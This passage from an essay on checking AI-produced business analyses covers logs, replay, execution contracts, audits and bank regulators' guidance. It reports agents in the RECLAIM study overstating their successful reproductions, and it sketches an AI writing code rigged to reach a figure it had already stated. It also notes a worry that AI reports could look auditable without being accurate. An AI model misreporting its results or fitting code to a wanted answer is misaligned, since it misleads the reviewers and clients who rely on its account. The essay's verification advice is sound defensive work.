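So who holds that copy matters more than how the chain works. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator of a system also keeps its log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. Its alternatives include timestamps from an outside service and public logs that accept new entries but no changes, like those browsers use to check website certificates. A small firm can get much of the benefit more cheaply if the vendor emails the latest hash to the client or reviewer when it delivers the analysis, and the recipient keeps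 the message. Any log the vendor produces later has to contain the same hash.

This would have made one part of the Equity Funding fraud harder, because staff prepared supporting papers only after the auditors asked for them. It would not have stopped them from recording false loans. Li and Xia (2026) stress in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* that a valid signature proves neither that an event took place nor that the record is complete. The reviewer still needs to get a copy of the ledger directly from the accounts department and compare its hash with the one in the log.

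Privacy also limits what a log can retain, because prompts and data files often contain personal details that a company should not keep forever. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the software erases the sensitive contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes its checks. A later reviewer can confirm that an operation took place but can't examine the data behind it. Whoever sets the retention period should consider how long people will rely on the analysis.

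### Duties to keep a log

Ojewale and colleagues explain that Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging, so that regulators can check whether a system operated as intended. Whether the requirement applies depends on what the system is for. It may cover a system that scores individual borrowers, but it doesn't cover a sales forecast or a company valuation merely because an AI system produced the number. The Act's obligations take effect in stages, so providers need to check which date applies to them. The US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework also calls for records that support oversight and investigation.

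Anyone who commissions an ordinary business analysis should ask for the log in the contract or the original request, because the software can't go back and record a row count that it didn't save at the time.

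## Requiring computation that can be run again

A reviewer who has the log, the data and the code can rerun the recorded computation and check whether it gives the same result. This is called replay, and it is the strongest substitute for missing workings because the code is a complete set of workings. To make replay possible, the client should require, before the analysis starts, that every number in the report come from code or formulas that the reviewer can run on the same data. The AI system may still write the code, suggest the method and draft the text.

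Sending a chatbot the same request again is not replay, because it may write a different program the second time.

### What has to stay the same

Replay requires everything that affects the result to be the same as in the original run.

| What to fix | How it could change the result | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Staff add and correct records after the analysis. | A snapshot of the files, with their hashes |
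| Code | Somebody edits a script or runs the scripts in another order. | Every script, including those that clean the data, and the order of running them |
| Software versions | An update changes how a function works. | A list of exact versions, or a copy of the whole environment |
| Random seeds | A simulation draws different random numbers. | The seed, which is the number that starts the random sequence |
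| Outside conditions | The code reads today's date or a live exchange rate. | The values that the original run used |
| Steps done by a language model | The same request produces a different reply. | The request, the model version and every reply |

Random numbers and outside conditions are easy to overlook. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) examined 443 notebooks linked to biomedical papers. A notebook is a file that combines code, its output and written notes. In 114 of the notebooks, the code used random numbers, the clock, the computer's settings or something similar that can vary between runs.

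Language models are harder to run again with the same result. Most have a setting for randomness, usually called temperature, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely next word. But Cui and Alexander's estimates sometimes varied even at that setting. One reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the last digit. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions inside the model. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the reply then follows from that word. The provider may also update the model without changing its name.

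The practical solution is to save the model's replies and treat them as data. Suppose an AI system reads 3,000 customer complaints, labels each with a cause, and reports that 31% are about late delivery. Repeating the labelling may give a slightly different percentage. But if the system saved its labels, a reviewer can run the code that counts them, confirm that 930 complaints are labelled "late delivery", and read a sample of the complaints to check the labels.

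### How often shared code still works

Sharing code does not guarantee that anyone else can run it. Samuel's team created a fresh environment for each set of notebooks, installed the software the code seemed to need, and ran everything automatically. Only 59 of the 443 notebooks ran without errors, and only 15 reproduced the original output in every cell. Among the notebooks with errors, 45% failed because a software module was missing and 24% because a file was missing.

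This test was demanding because the team could infer only package names, not versions, where the original researchers had not listed their software, and nobody repaired notebooks by hand. But manual work can't replace missing data. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) describes an attempt to run 19 scientific notebooks by hand. Only two were fully reproducible, and 11 of the 15 that failed lacked data files.

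Success rates are much higher where journals enforce sharing. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) reports reruns of 110 papers from leading journals that require authors to publish their data and code. Teams reproduced the results in 85% of cases, after fixing file paths and installing missing packages where necessary. Brodeur and colleagues regard 85% as a possible upper bound, because the papers weren't a random sample and most of the journals have an editor who checks the code before publication.

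A broader project looked at social science papers published between 2009 and 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Analysts tested 143 papers, including some whose data they had to reconstruct, and reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) defined an approximate match as within 15% of the original figures, or within 0.05 for p-values.

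With the original data and code, analysts reproduced 77% of papers precisely and 91% at least approximately. When they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, those figures fell to 11% and 38%. Even with the original data and code, Miske and colleagues could get the results of only about six in ten papers by doing little more than running the code.

A high success rate can also leave out the papers that nobody could test. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) cites a study of management science in which 95% of papers were fully or largely reproducible, but the figure fell to 68% when papers with inaccessible data were included. Someone commissioning an AI analysis should therefore have a colleague run the code on another computer at delivery, while the analyst can still supply a missing file.

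### AI agents that try to reproduce research

Reviewers may want an AI agent to rerun the computation. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference. Each agent had to reproduce one result from each paper within a set tolerance, using whatever its authors had released. The table gives the success rate of the best agent in each group of papers.

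| What the authors released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and the trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the runs from their logs and output files. A run scored zero if the agent copied a number from the paper or typed it into the code. The agents reported 128 successful reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, and the grader confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, listing 19 when the grader found 27. In 63 of the 400 runs, the main failure was that the agent rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures.

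These results probably understate what the best current agents can do. Salunkhe's group left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and each agent tried each paper only once. Random seeds or different hardware may also have caused some of the failures. Training a machine-learning model is much more demanding than rerunning a sales analysis. Salunkhe and colleagues also note that recent models have almost fully solved an earlier benchmark in which all the released code was known to work. An agent can reasonably do the rerun, but the reviewer should check the output files instead of relying on the agent's report of success.

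### Why a reproducible result can be wrong

Rerunning a program tests whether it produces the reported number, but a program with a mistake in it can pass that test. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, which contained a formula error, would have given −0.1% every time somebody recalculated it.

Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers they examined. Some datasets contained many duplicate records, and some programs used a different statistical model from the one in the article. Not every error changed a paper's conclusions. The true share of papers with errors is probably higher than a quarter, because the reviewers may have missed some errors, and only about 30% of the papers came with the raw data and the code that cleaned it.

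A program can also answer the wrong question even if it has no technical faults. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who wants the region with the highest average revenue per active customer in the previous quarter, excluding trial accounts. An AI system could use total revenue, include the trial accounts or choose the wrong kind of quarter, and still return the name of a region. The invented figures below, which already exclude trial accounts, show how easily this can happen.

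| Region | Active customers | Customers who bought something | Revenue | Revenue per active customer | Revenue per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 40 | £600,000 | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| South | 25 | 20 | £400,000 | £16,000 | £20,000 |
| West | 30 | 18 | £378,000 | £12,600 | £21,000 |

The right answer is South. A query that adds up the revenue but doesn't divide it by the number of customers returns North. A query that joins customers to their purchases before dividing may return West, because an ordinary join drops the customers who bought nothing. The correct query and the two wrong ones all run without errors, and each repeats its own answer on every replay.

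### Execution contracts

To make such mistakes easier to find, Dutta and Moharir propose an execution contract, a short structured record of the intended calculation, which the AI system writes before or alongside the query. For the revenue question, the contract states which customers and dates to include, which tables to use and how to join them, which column identifies the region, and what to divide by what. A reviewer or a program can then compare the contract with both the request and the query.

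They list seven checks for the recorded calculation.

| Check | What the reviewer asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Does the record include every choice the calculation needs? | It does not specify which quarter. |
| Executable | Is there a query or program to run? | Only a written explanation exists. |
| Schema-valid | Do the tables and columns exist? | The query uses a customer region column, but the database has only the sales office's region. |
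| Operator-faithful | Do the operations match the request? | The query adds up revenue instead of averaging it. |
| Replayable | Does it give the same result with the same data and software? | Nobody saved the data as they were that day. |
| Answer-consistent | Does the written answer match the output? | The query returns South and the report says North. |
| Auditable | Can somebody inspect the calculation and its assumptions? | The system stored only the final answer. |

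Contracts need careful reading too. Dutta and Moharir's own sample contract for the revenue question joins customers to last quarter's revenue and then counts the customers, but does not specify the type of join. With an ordinary join, the contract would return West in the example above.

A test of the idea used 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a collection of database questions with reference queries. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered each question under three sets of instructions. A program compared the structure of the model's queries with the reference queries and scored four of the checks directly: whether the query ran, whether the tables and columns existed, whether the operations matched, and whether the answer followed from the query.

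| Instructions | Correct answers | Correct answers that failed the checks | Share that failed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the query | 20 | 11 | 55.0% | 31.5–76.9% |
| Summarise the steps, then write the query | 22 | 13 | 59.1% | 36.4–79.3% |
| Write a contract, then the query | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 25.6–67.2% |

About half of the correct answers therefore came from queries that failed the checks. A wrong query can give the right answer by luck. If South's revenue in the example had been £700,000, simply adding up revenue would also have returned South, and the mistake might have gone unnoticed until the next quarter.

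The percentages are very uncertain because each is based on only 20 to 24 correct answers. The intervals overlap so much that the experiment does not show whether writing a contract first helps. The program could also fail a valid query that was written differently from the reference, so the share of correct answers that came from a wrong calculation may be lower. The model answered at most 24% of the questions correctly, so the rates may be quite different for a stronger system.

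Passing the checks was not strong evidence of a correct answer either. Across the three sets of instructions, 122 queries passed, but the published counts imply that only 31 of them gave the reference answer. Dutta and Moharir say that when a valid calculation gives a wrong answer, the question may be ambiguous or the reference answer may reflect only one of several reasonable interpretations. The checks may also have missed some errors.

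### How to review a program

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim in a report, the program or proof meant to support it, and the result of running that program. Running the program again checks only the step from the program to its result. The paper proposes a "fidelity audit" to check whether the program addresses the claim as stated.

Their audit begins by copying out the claims word for word, so that nobody can replace one with something easier to verify. If a claim is ambiguous, the auditor lists every reading. In their example, an author writes that the largest value of *x*e⁻ˣ, for *x* ≥ 0, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if the author meant exactly 0.37 and true if the author was rounding. Only the author can say which. In a business report, "sales grew by 5%" is ambiguous in the same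 way unless the writer specifies whether the figure is adjusted for inflation.

The full audit has nine steps. For an ordinary analysis, a reviewer can do the essential work in four:

1. Run the code in a clean environment. Use a computer or container that has never held the project, install the listed versions, and check the hashes of the data files. Delete any old output first, so that the program can't simply read back a saved result.
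2. Match every reported figure to an output, including figures in charts and footnotes. Mark any figure without a matching output as unsupported.
3. Compare the code with the request. Write down in plain words what the code does, working from the code alone, and then look for differences from the request. The AI system's own explanation should stay out of this step, because it may describe what the system meant to do.
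4. Change one input and run the code again. Choose an input that ought to affect the result, and work out roughly what should happen before running it.

In the revenue example, the reviewer could relabel a South customer who spent £30,000 as a trial account. South's revenue should fall to £370,000 and its customer count to 24, so the average should fall from £16,000 to about £15,417. If it stays at £16,000, the program is not excluding trial accounts properly. South ranks highest either way, so the reviewer has to check the average as well as the ranking.

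The same test would have exposed Reinhart and Rogoff's formula, since changing Belgium's growth rate would not have changed their average for high-debt countries.

No one has measured this audit's detection rate. Eigner and colleagues did not run it on their own example, and they warn that an AI auditor may misread a claim the same way as the AI that wrote the program. Someone who knows what the client wanted should therefore do the third step, or at least check it.

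### Stating the plan before seeing the data

Comparing the code with the request is easier if the AI system wrote down its plan beforehand. Dutta and Moharir recommend that, by default, the system should plan from the question and the names of the tables and columns, before it sees any values. Otherwise it could choose a method after seeing the result and then present it as the original plan. Eigner's group applies a similar rule in a statistical analysis tool, which fixes all the code before the first run.

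Planning the analysis before seeing the data can't be an absolute rule. An analyst has to look at the data to find duplicates or outliers, and may learn that a column does not contain what its name suggests. In such cases, Dutta and Moharir want the system to record why it needed to see the values and how they changed the plan. Their experiment did not test whether planning first reduces errors.

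Some products already have a plan mode, in which an AI agent proposes steps for the user to approve before it starts work. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a plan mode for Excel at Microsoft. Twenty-four people each did one task with plan mode and a similar task without it. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a holiday from a table of destinations.

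With plan mode, the agent asked questions first, and participants answered 88 of 99. They then needed fewer rounds of changes to the finished workbook (an average of 1.4, compared with 2.2 without it). But the workbooks had similar features, and the tasks took slightly longer (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8). Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the agent's first plan.

The tasks depended on personal preference, so Kumar and colleagues did not measure whether the workbooks were correct. Their agent read the existing workbook before planning, and it had instructions to limit the plan to seven one-sentence steps without technical details. Such a plan could show that the agent intended to average revenue by region, but probably not how it would join the tables. Participants' answers to the agent's questions may be more useful to a reviewer, because they record what the user wanted. Participants'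 approval of the plan is weaker evidence, since most accepted it unchanged.

### Code written to fit an answer

If a user asks for the code behind a number the model has already written, the model may produce a program designed to reach that number. For the project that the AI system valued at £1.29m instead of the correct £0.60m, the system could write a script that discounts every inflow correctly but starts with an inflow of £2.16m instead of £2.0m, perhaps with a comment about inflation. The script would return £1.29m every time it ran, and a reviewer who checked only the discounting would find nothing wrong. Comparing the inputs with the client's request would expose the change.

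A log makes it easier to detect code that was written after the figure it is meant to produce, because the figure appears in the conversation before any program has calculated it. The log may also contain several versions of the program with different results, in which case the reviewer should ask why the system chose the last one. Without a log, the main warning signs are unexplained adjustments and constants typed directly into the code.

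A result from code written afterwards still follows from the data if the inputs are right, the method fits the request and the program responds properly to changes. The timing matters more when several methods would have been reasonable, because the system may have chosen the one that gave the expected number. In that case, it is worth running the alternatives too. A simpler course is to discard the original figure, have somebody who has not seen it write a new program from the request, and report whatever that program returns.

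### Judgements that cannot be reduced to code

Some parts of an analysis depend on judgement, such as how fast a market will grow, which companies are similar enough to compare, or whether a company will lose a lawsuit. A program can use these judgements but can't establish that they are right. Judgement affects results even when the data are fixed. In a project summarised by the Center for Open Science, at least five analysts independently reanalysed each of 100 papers, using whatever method they thought best. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same result as the original, although 74% reached the same conclusion.

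A judgement is best kept as a separate, labelled input, with a record of who made it, when, and on what evidence. The reviewer can then change it and see how much depends on it. In the valuation, for example, the 4% annual growth in inflows is a forecast. With growth of 2%, the correct net present value falls from £0.60m to £0.29m, and with no growth it is about −£0.01m. The project breaks even at growth of about 0.1% a year. An investor who only wants to know whether the project is worth more than it costs therefore doesn't need to settle whether growth will be 2% or 4%.

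If the decision does depend on the judgement, the reviewer can give the same evidence to someone else who knows the subject and ask for an independent answer. If a language model made the judgement, the second opinion should come from a person or a different model.

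## Planning the review and deciding what to sign

A reviewer rarely has time to trace every input, build a second version, read the trace and the log, and replay the code for every figure in a report. Someone has to choose which checks to run on each figure, and then sign an analysis that nobody has fully checked.

### Materiality and risk

The choice starts with materiality, the size above which an error could change the client's decision. The project that an AI system valued at £1.29m was worth £0.60m, so the error was £0.69m. If the investor will go ahead with any project worth more than it costs, only an overstatement of more than £1.29m would change the decision, and this error makes no difference. But if the investor can afford only one project, and a rival is worth £1.0m, an overstatement of more than £0.29m matters, and the £0.69m error leads to the wrong choice. A reviewer therefore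 can't set materiality without knowing what the client will use the number for.

*Risk Assessment For Spreadsheet Developments* (Butler, 2008) describes how tax inspectors at HM Customs and Excise, then the UK authority for VAT and duties, chose which spreadsheets to inspect. Reading every formula in every spreadsheet would have cost too much, so the inspectors worked in stages and could stop after any stage.

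They first estimated the impact of an error, including the money at risk, the regulatory consequences and the damage to the organisation's reputation. If the organisation reused a spreadsheet as a template, they counted the error's effect over a year or some other convenient period. They then judged how likely errors were by asking whether the developer understood the subject, whether a clear specification existed, how thoroughly anyone had tested the spreadsheet, and what prevented bad data from getting in. They opened the file only after that, counted its sheets and distinct formulas, and decided whether the money at risk justified a full inspection.

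The first two stages need no workings, so they suit an AI result that comes without any. A request that staff send to a chatbot every month counts as a template. The questions about likelihood need only small changes, such as asking whether the person who wrote the request knew the subject. At the third stage, the reviewer can count not formulas but the inputs and the figures that affect the decision.

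Butler warns auditors not to be reassured just because documentation exists, since good documentation was rare. The warning applies even more to AI systems, which can produce a user guide and a test plan in seconds. He says the inspectors used the method "with some success", but gives no figures on errors in the spreadsheets they decided not to inspect.

### What a check costs

Verifying a claim takes more effort than the check itself. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) divides this effort into three costs. Representation cost is the effort of putting a claim into a form that can be checked. Checking cost is the effort of doing the check. Trust cost is the effort of finding out whether the check is reliable and covers what it should.

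In one invented example, an AI agent reports that a new method scores 58.1 on a set of mathematics problems, against 52.3 for an older method, a gain of 5.8. Both scores are correct, but the new one comes from a dataset labelled "test" and the old one from a dataset labelled "test_v1", so the gain isn't evidence that the new method is better. A reviewer with only a prose report might spend about 40 minutes rerunning the new method on a specialised processor, get 58.1 again and approve the claim. If the report had listed each score beside the settings that produced it, the reviewer could have compared the two labels and found the problem in about three seconds.

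The slow check was also less useful, because the number it tested was right. Qian and Ge recommend breaking a claim into its parts and doing the easy checks first. But the three-second check is possible only if somebody has already recorded which dataset each score used. Recording this usually takes little effort during the analysis and a great deal afterwards.

Reviewers can easily forget how much they are still taking on trust. Matching labels would not prove that the two datasets were the same, since somebody could have changed one file without renaming it. Comparing the files' hashes would show whether they were identical. Qian and Ge also worry that AI systems will learn to produce reports that look easy to audit without being more accurate, for example by attaching a source to every claim whether or not the source supports it.

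Reviewers can measure how reliably they catch errors by having a colleague plant some in a copy of the report. Suppose the colleague plants five, and the reviewer finds three of them along with two real errors. The estimated detection rate is 60%, which suggests that the report had about 2/0.6 = 3.3 real errors and that one or two remain. With only five planted errors, this estimate is very rough, because finding three of five is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Qian and Ge also warn that a reviewer who finds conspicuous planted errors may still miss ordinary omissions.

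### Which method finds which error

The table covers the six kinds of error described at the start and the five ways of looking for them. "Locate" means the method can point to the faulty value or step, "reveal" means it can show that something is wrong but not where, and "miss" means the error will probably get through. These marks are based on how each method works and are not measured detection rates. Outside tests are those that need only the inputs and outputs, and they include tracing the inputs to their sources.

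| Kind of error | Outside tests | Second version | Reasoning trace | Log | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Locate: tracing an input to its source finds the false value. | Miss, unless the builder goes back to the original records. | Locate, if the trace states the value. | Miss: a hash identifies the file but does not show that its contents are true. | Miss: the same false value gives the same result. |
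| Wrong selection of data | Reveal: row counts, totals or dates differ from the source. | Reveal: a different selection usually gives a different figure. | Locate, if the trace states the rows or years. | Locate: row counts show where records dropped out. | Miss: the same filter runs again. |
| Wrong method | Miss, unless the method breaks a rule that the reviewer tests. | Reveal: another method gives another figure, though either may be right. | Locate, if the model used the method it describes. | Locate, if somebody compares the recorded queries with the request. | Miss: the same method runs again. |
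| Omission | Miss: a forgotten cost breaks no rule. | Reveal, if the second builder remembers the item. | Miss, unless somebody compares the assumptions with a list made beforehand. | Miss: a step that nobody took leaves no entry. | Miss: the program leaves the item out again. |
| Wrong calculation | Reveal, if the test suits the mistake and the procedure stays the same. | Reveal, and comparing subtotals may then locate it. | Locate: recalculating each figure finds the first wrong one. | Locate, if the log contains the operation. | Miss: the same formula runs again. |
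| Wrong transfer into the report | Reveal, if related figures no longer agree. | Reveal: the second figure differs from the printed one. | Locate: the trace and the report give different figures. | Locate: the last recorded output differs from the report. | Locate: the program's output differs from the report. |

Replay does badly because the column covers only the rerun. A reviewer who then reads the code, or reruns it with a changed input, can find many wrong selections, methods and calculations.

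Omissions are the hardest errors to find. The easiest safeguard is to list what the analysis should contain before reading it. For a restaurant's profit forecast, the list might include rent, wages, food, energy, tax and the weeks it is closed.

A reviewer with one working day for an analysis that arrived without code might divide the time like this:

1. Spend half an hour agreeing the decision and the materiality with the client, and listing what the analysis should contain.
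2. Spend an hour tracing the main inputs and checking row counts, totals and limits.
3. Spend half an hour reading whatever trace or log exists, looking for assumptions and lost records.
4. Spend three hours building a second version of the headline figure from the client's request.
5. Spend an hour on any differences and an hour on the report.

If code is available, running and reading it can replace most of the fourth step. The checks that take little effort come early because a serious failure there ends the review. If the ledger is missing a month of sales, for example, building a second version is pointless until somebody supplies the missing data. To keep the second version independent, a reviewer should do the third step after the fourth, or have somebody else do it.

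### Choosing which figures to check

Suppose a report contains 40 figures, two of which are wrong, and the reviewer picks ten at random. The chance that the sample contains neither wrong figure is (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or about 56%, so the chance that it contains at least one is about 44%. Reviewers also miss errors in figures they check. If each check detects an error 60% of the time, the chance of finding at least one is

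0.385 × 0.60 + 0.058 × 0.84 ≈ 0.28,

where 0.385 is the chance that the sample contains exactly one wrong figure, 0.058 is the chance that it contains both, and 0.84 is the chance of catching at least one of two.

Enlarging the sample improves the odds slowly. The reviewer would have to pick 31 of the 40 figures to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the two wrong ones. Because a check can miss an error, even checking all 40 would find at least one error only 84% of the time, and both only 36% of the time. Finding no errors in ten figures is also weak evidence that the other 30 are correct. If nine of the 40 were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

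Reviewers are much more likely to find an error that affects the decision if they choose figures by their effect on it than if they sample at random. Suppose the decision depends on only five of the 40 figures, one of those five is wrong, and a check of a wrong figure finds the error 60% of the time. A random sample of ten includes the wrong figure a quarter of the time, so the reviewer has a 15% chance of finding the error. A reviewer who checks all five has a 60% chance. Checking each of the five twice takes the same ten checks as the random sample and raises the chance to 84%, provided the second check uses a method that doesn't miss the same errors as the first.

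The reviewer can use the second version to find out which figures matter, by testing how far each input has to move before the decision changes. In the £8.0m project, correctly valued at £0.60m, the investor breaks even if the inflows are 7% lower than stated, if the cost is 7.5% higher, if the discount rate is 10.7% instead of 8%, or if the inflows grow by 0.1% a year instead of 4%. A signed contract fixes the cost, and the growth forecast, though uncertain, would have to be almost entirely wrong to change the decision. The first inflow deserves the most attention, because the later inflows are calculated from it and overstating it by £0.14m would be enough to change the decision.

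A few random checks are still worthwhile, because only a random sample can indicate how common errors are in the rest of the report. If two of five randomly chosen minor figures are wrong, the reviewer has good reason to distrust the major ones too.

### When checking costs more than the AI saved

An obvious objection is that an AI system can write a report in minutes, while checking it carefully can take longer than doing the work without AI. In *Auditing an AI Report and Verifying its Inferences*, Blount (2026) accepts that a responsible review may take hours or even days. He expects the reviewer to become the bottleneck and suggests that they may then start sampling the chain of reasoning instead of verifying it. His article is a commentary and contains no measurements, but checking 40 figures at 15 minutes each would take ten hours, or five inspection sessions under the two-hour limit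 Panko recommends for each. A reviewer with one afternoon will either check only some of the figures or rush through all of them.

People under time pressure are more likely to over-rely on a system, accepting its output when the evidence doesn't justify it. The experiments described earlier show some signs of over-reliance, such as the overconfidence of people who inspected spreadsheets and the number of Excel users who accepted an agent's first plan unchanged, but none tested it directly. One precaution is to require reviewers to write down what each check compared, because they can't do this truthfully if they only read a figure and found it plausible.

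The time saved by using an AI system is easy to miscalculate, because work by people needs review too. Suppose an analyst would take 20 hours to build a forecast and a colleague would take five hours to review it, for a total of 25 hours. If an AI system produces the forecast in minutes but the review takes 12 hours because there are no workings, the AI still saves 13 hours. If the review takes 30 hours, using the AI adds five hours. Getting code from the system at the start might bring the review back towards five hours.

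Spending on a check should be limited by the loss it is expected to prevent, not by what the AI saved. Suppose a 10% chance of an error that would cost the client £200,000, an expected loss of £20,000. A check that catches 60% of such errors is worth up to £12,000, even if the AI saved only £1,000 of an analyst's time. A second check that catches 60% of the remaining errors is worth up to another £4,800. If the error would cost only £2,000, the first check is worth up to £120, and the reviewer should probably do half an hour of simple tests and stop. The probability of an error is always a guess, but the decision often stays the same even if the guess is wrong by a factor of two.

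So the objection is a good reason not to check minor analyses in full. If an important analysis would take more work to check than to do by hand, it makes sense to do it by hand or to have the AI system write code that somebody can read.

Blount would also have a program do part of the review. In his example from securities lending, a rule classifies the market as tightening when new loans exceed returns while the supply of shares falls and fees rise. If someone writes the facts and the rule in a formal language, a program can prove that the conclusion follows from them, but not that the facts are right. Blount leaves checking the facts to people. An experienced trader, for example, might recognise that supply only appeared to fall because fewer lenders had reported.

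### What regulators ask for

The main US guidance on checking banks' models was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, until the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, asks for closer scrutiny of more material models. It bases materiality on the model's purpose and on exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on the model. The people who challenge a model should have the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed.

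The regulators accept that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or method. The bank should still learn what it can about the model's design and the data behind it, and compare the model's results with real outcomes. If it isn't practical to examine the theory behind a model, the bank can compare it with other models instead. These checks closely resemble the outside tests and the second version.

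But SR 26-2 doesn't cover the analyses a chatbot produces, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. It also excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, which would probably have put Reinhart and Rogoff's averages out of scope. If an AI system writes a program that fits an ordinary statistical model, the resulting model may well fall under the guidance even though the system that wrote it does not. The guidance is not binding, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they also planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

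In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC calls AI "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend on the consequences of failure rather than the system's sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists reversibility, explainability and provenance among the factors a bank may consider, and stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

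Audit regulators have mostly addressed auditors' own use of AI. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) describes its guidance on generative and agentic tools as the first from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that the guidance creates no new auditing standards but explains how the existing ones apply. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists four routes to "appropriate confidence" in an output: the design of the system, certification, staff training and governance, and human review. It leaves the amount of each to professional judgement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board has begun a series of four guides on managing the quality of AI tools (Umesh, *IAASB issues initial guidance on AI tools in audit quality management*,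 2026).

The American Institute of CPAs' October 2026 practice aid is more relevant to results that come without workings, because half of it concerns AI that the audited company uses. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that the aid advises auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, including indirectly through other parts of the business.

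### Four possible decisions

At the end of the review, the reviewer has to choose among four decisions.

- Accept the result if the checks covered everything that could change the decision and any remaining differences are smaller than the materiality.
- Accept it for a limited use if it is good enough for one purpose but not for others. A rough market estimate might justify a £5,000 pilot but not a £2m factory. Under SR 26-2, a bank that urgently needs a model before validation should tell the people concerned about its limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.
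- Send it back for workings if the number matters and somebody could still supply the code, the log or the data. The request should name the missing items and go out before the system deletes its files.
- Refuse it if the reviewer has found a material error that nobody can correct, or if the decision is important and nobody can recalculate the result independently.

Refusing a result does not mean that it is wrong. A correct forecast may still lack enough support for a large loan.

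Reviewers under pressure may accept a result for limited use because that sounds more polite than refusing it. The limit should therefore be a specific amount, purpose or expiry date, and somebody has to be responsible for enforcing it.

### Wording the report

Like a model auditor, a reviewer without workings can report only the procedures performed or add an opinion on the result, but should keep the two apart. For the project valuation, supposing that the AI system had returned the right figure, the report might read:

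> An AI system produced the valuation of £0.60m in valuation-v3.pdf, dated 12 October 2026, but supplied no spreadsheet or code. The client will use the figure to decide whether to pay £8.0m for the project. An overstatement of £0.60m or more could change that decision. We checked the cost against the contract and the first year's inflow against the signed customer agreement. Before seeing the AI system's figure, we built our own calculation from the client's request. It gives £598,000, and we attach the spreadsheet. We did not test the forecast that inflows will grow by 4% a year. If growth is below about 0.1% a year, the project is worth less than it costs. We did not look for costs that the request left out, such as tax. We could not inspect the AI system's method, and we do not know whether it would value another project correctly. We found no error that would change the decision. The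 client may use the figure for this purchase until 31 December 2026, but not for a loan application or for any other project.

The attached spreadsheet gives the next reviewer something to inspect. The third paragraph states the break-even growth rate so the client can judge how much the untested forecast matters.

Readers learn much less from a vague sign-off. The OCC discloses that it used AI to help prepare its own framework and that the content "has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". Readers can tell from this that a person takes responsibility, but not what that person checked.

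Editing can also change the meaning of the report. Blount advises comparing the final prose with the analysis behind it, because an editor may remove a qualification or turn a conditional conclusion into a prediction. If a manager shortens the report above to "independently reviewed" on a slide, the board will not learn that nobody tested the growth forecast. The reviewer should ask to see any summary before it goes out.
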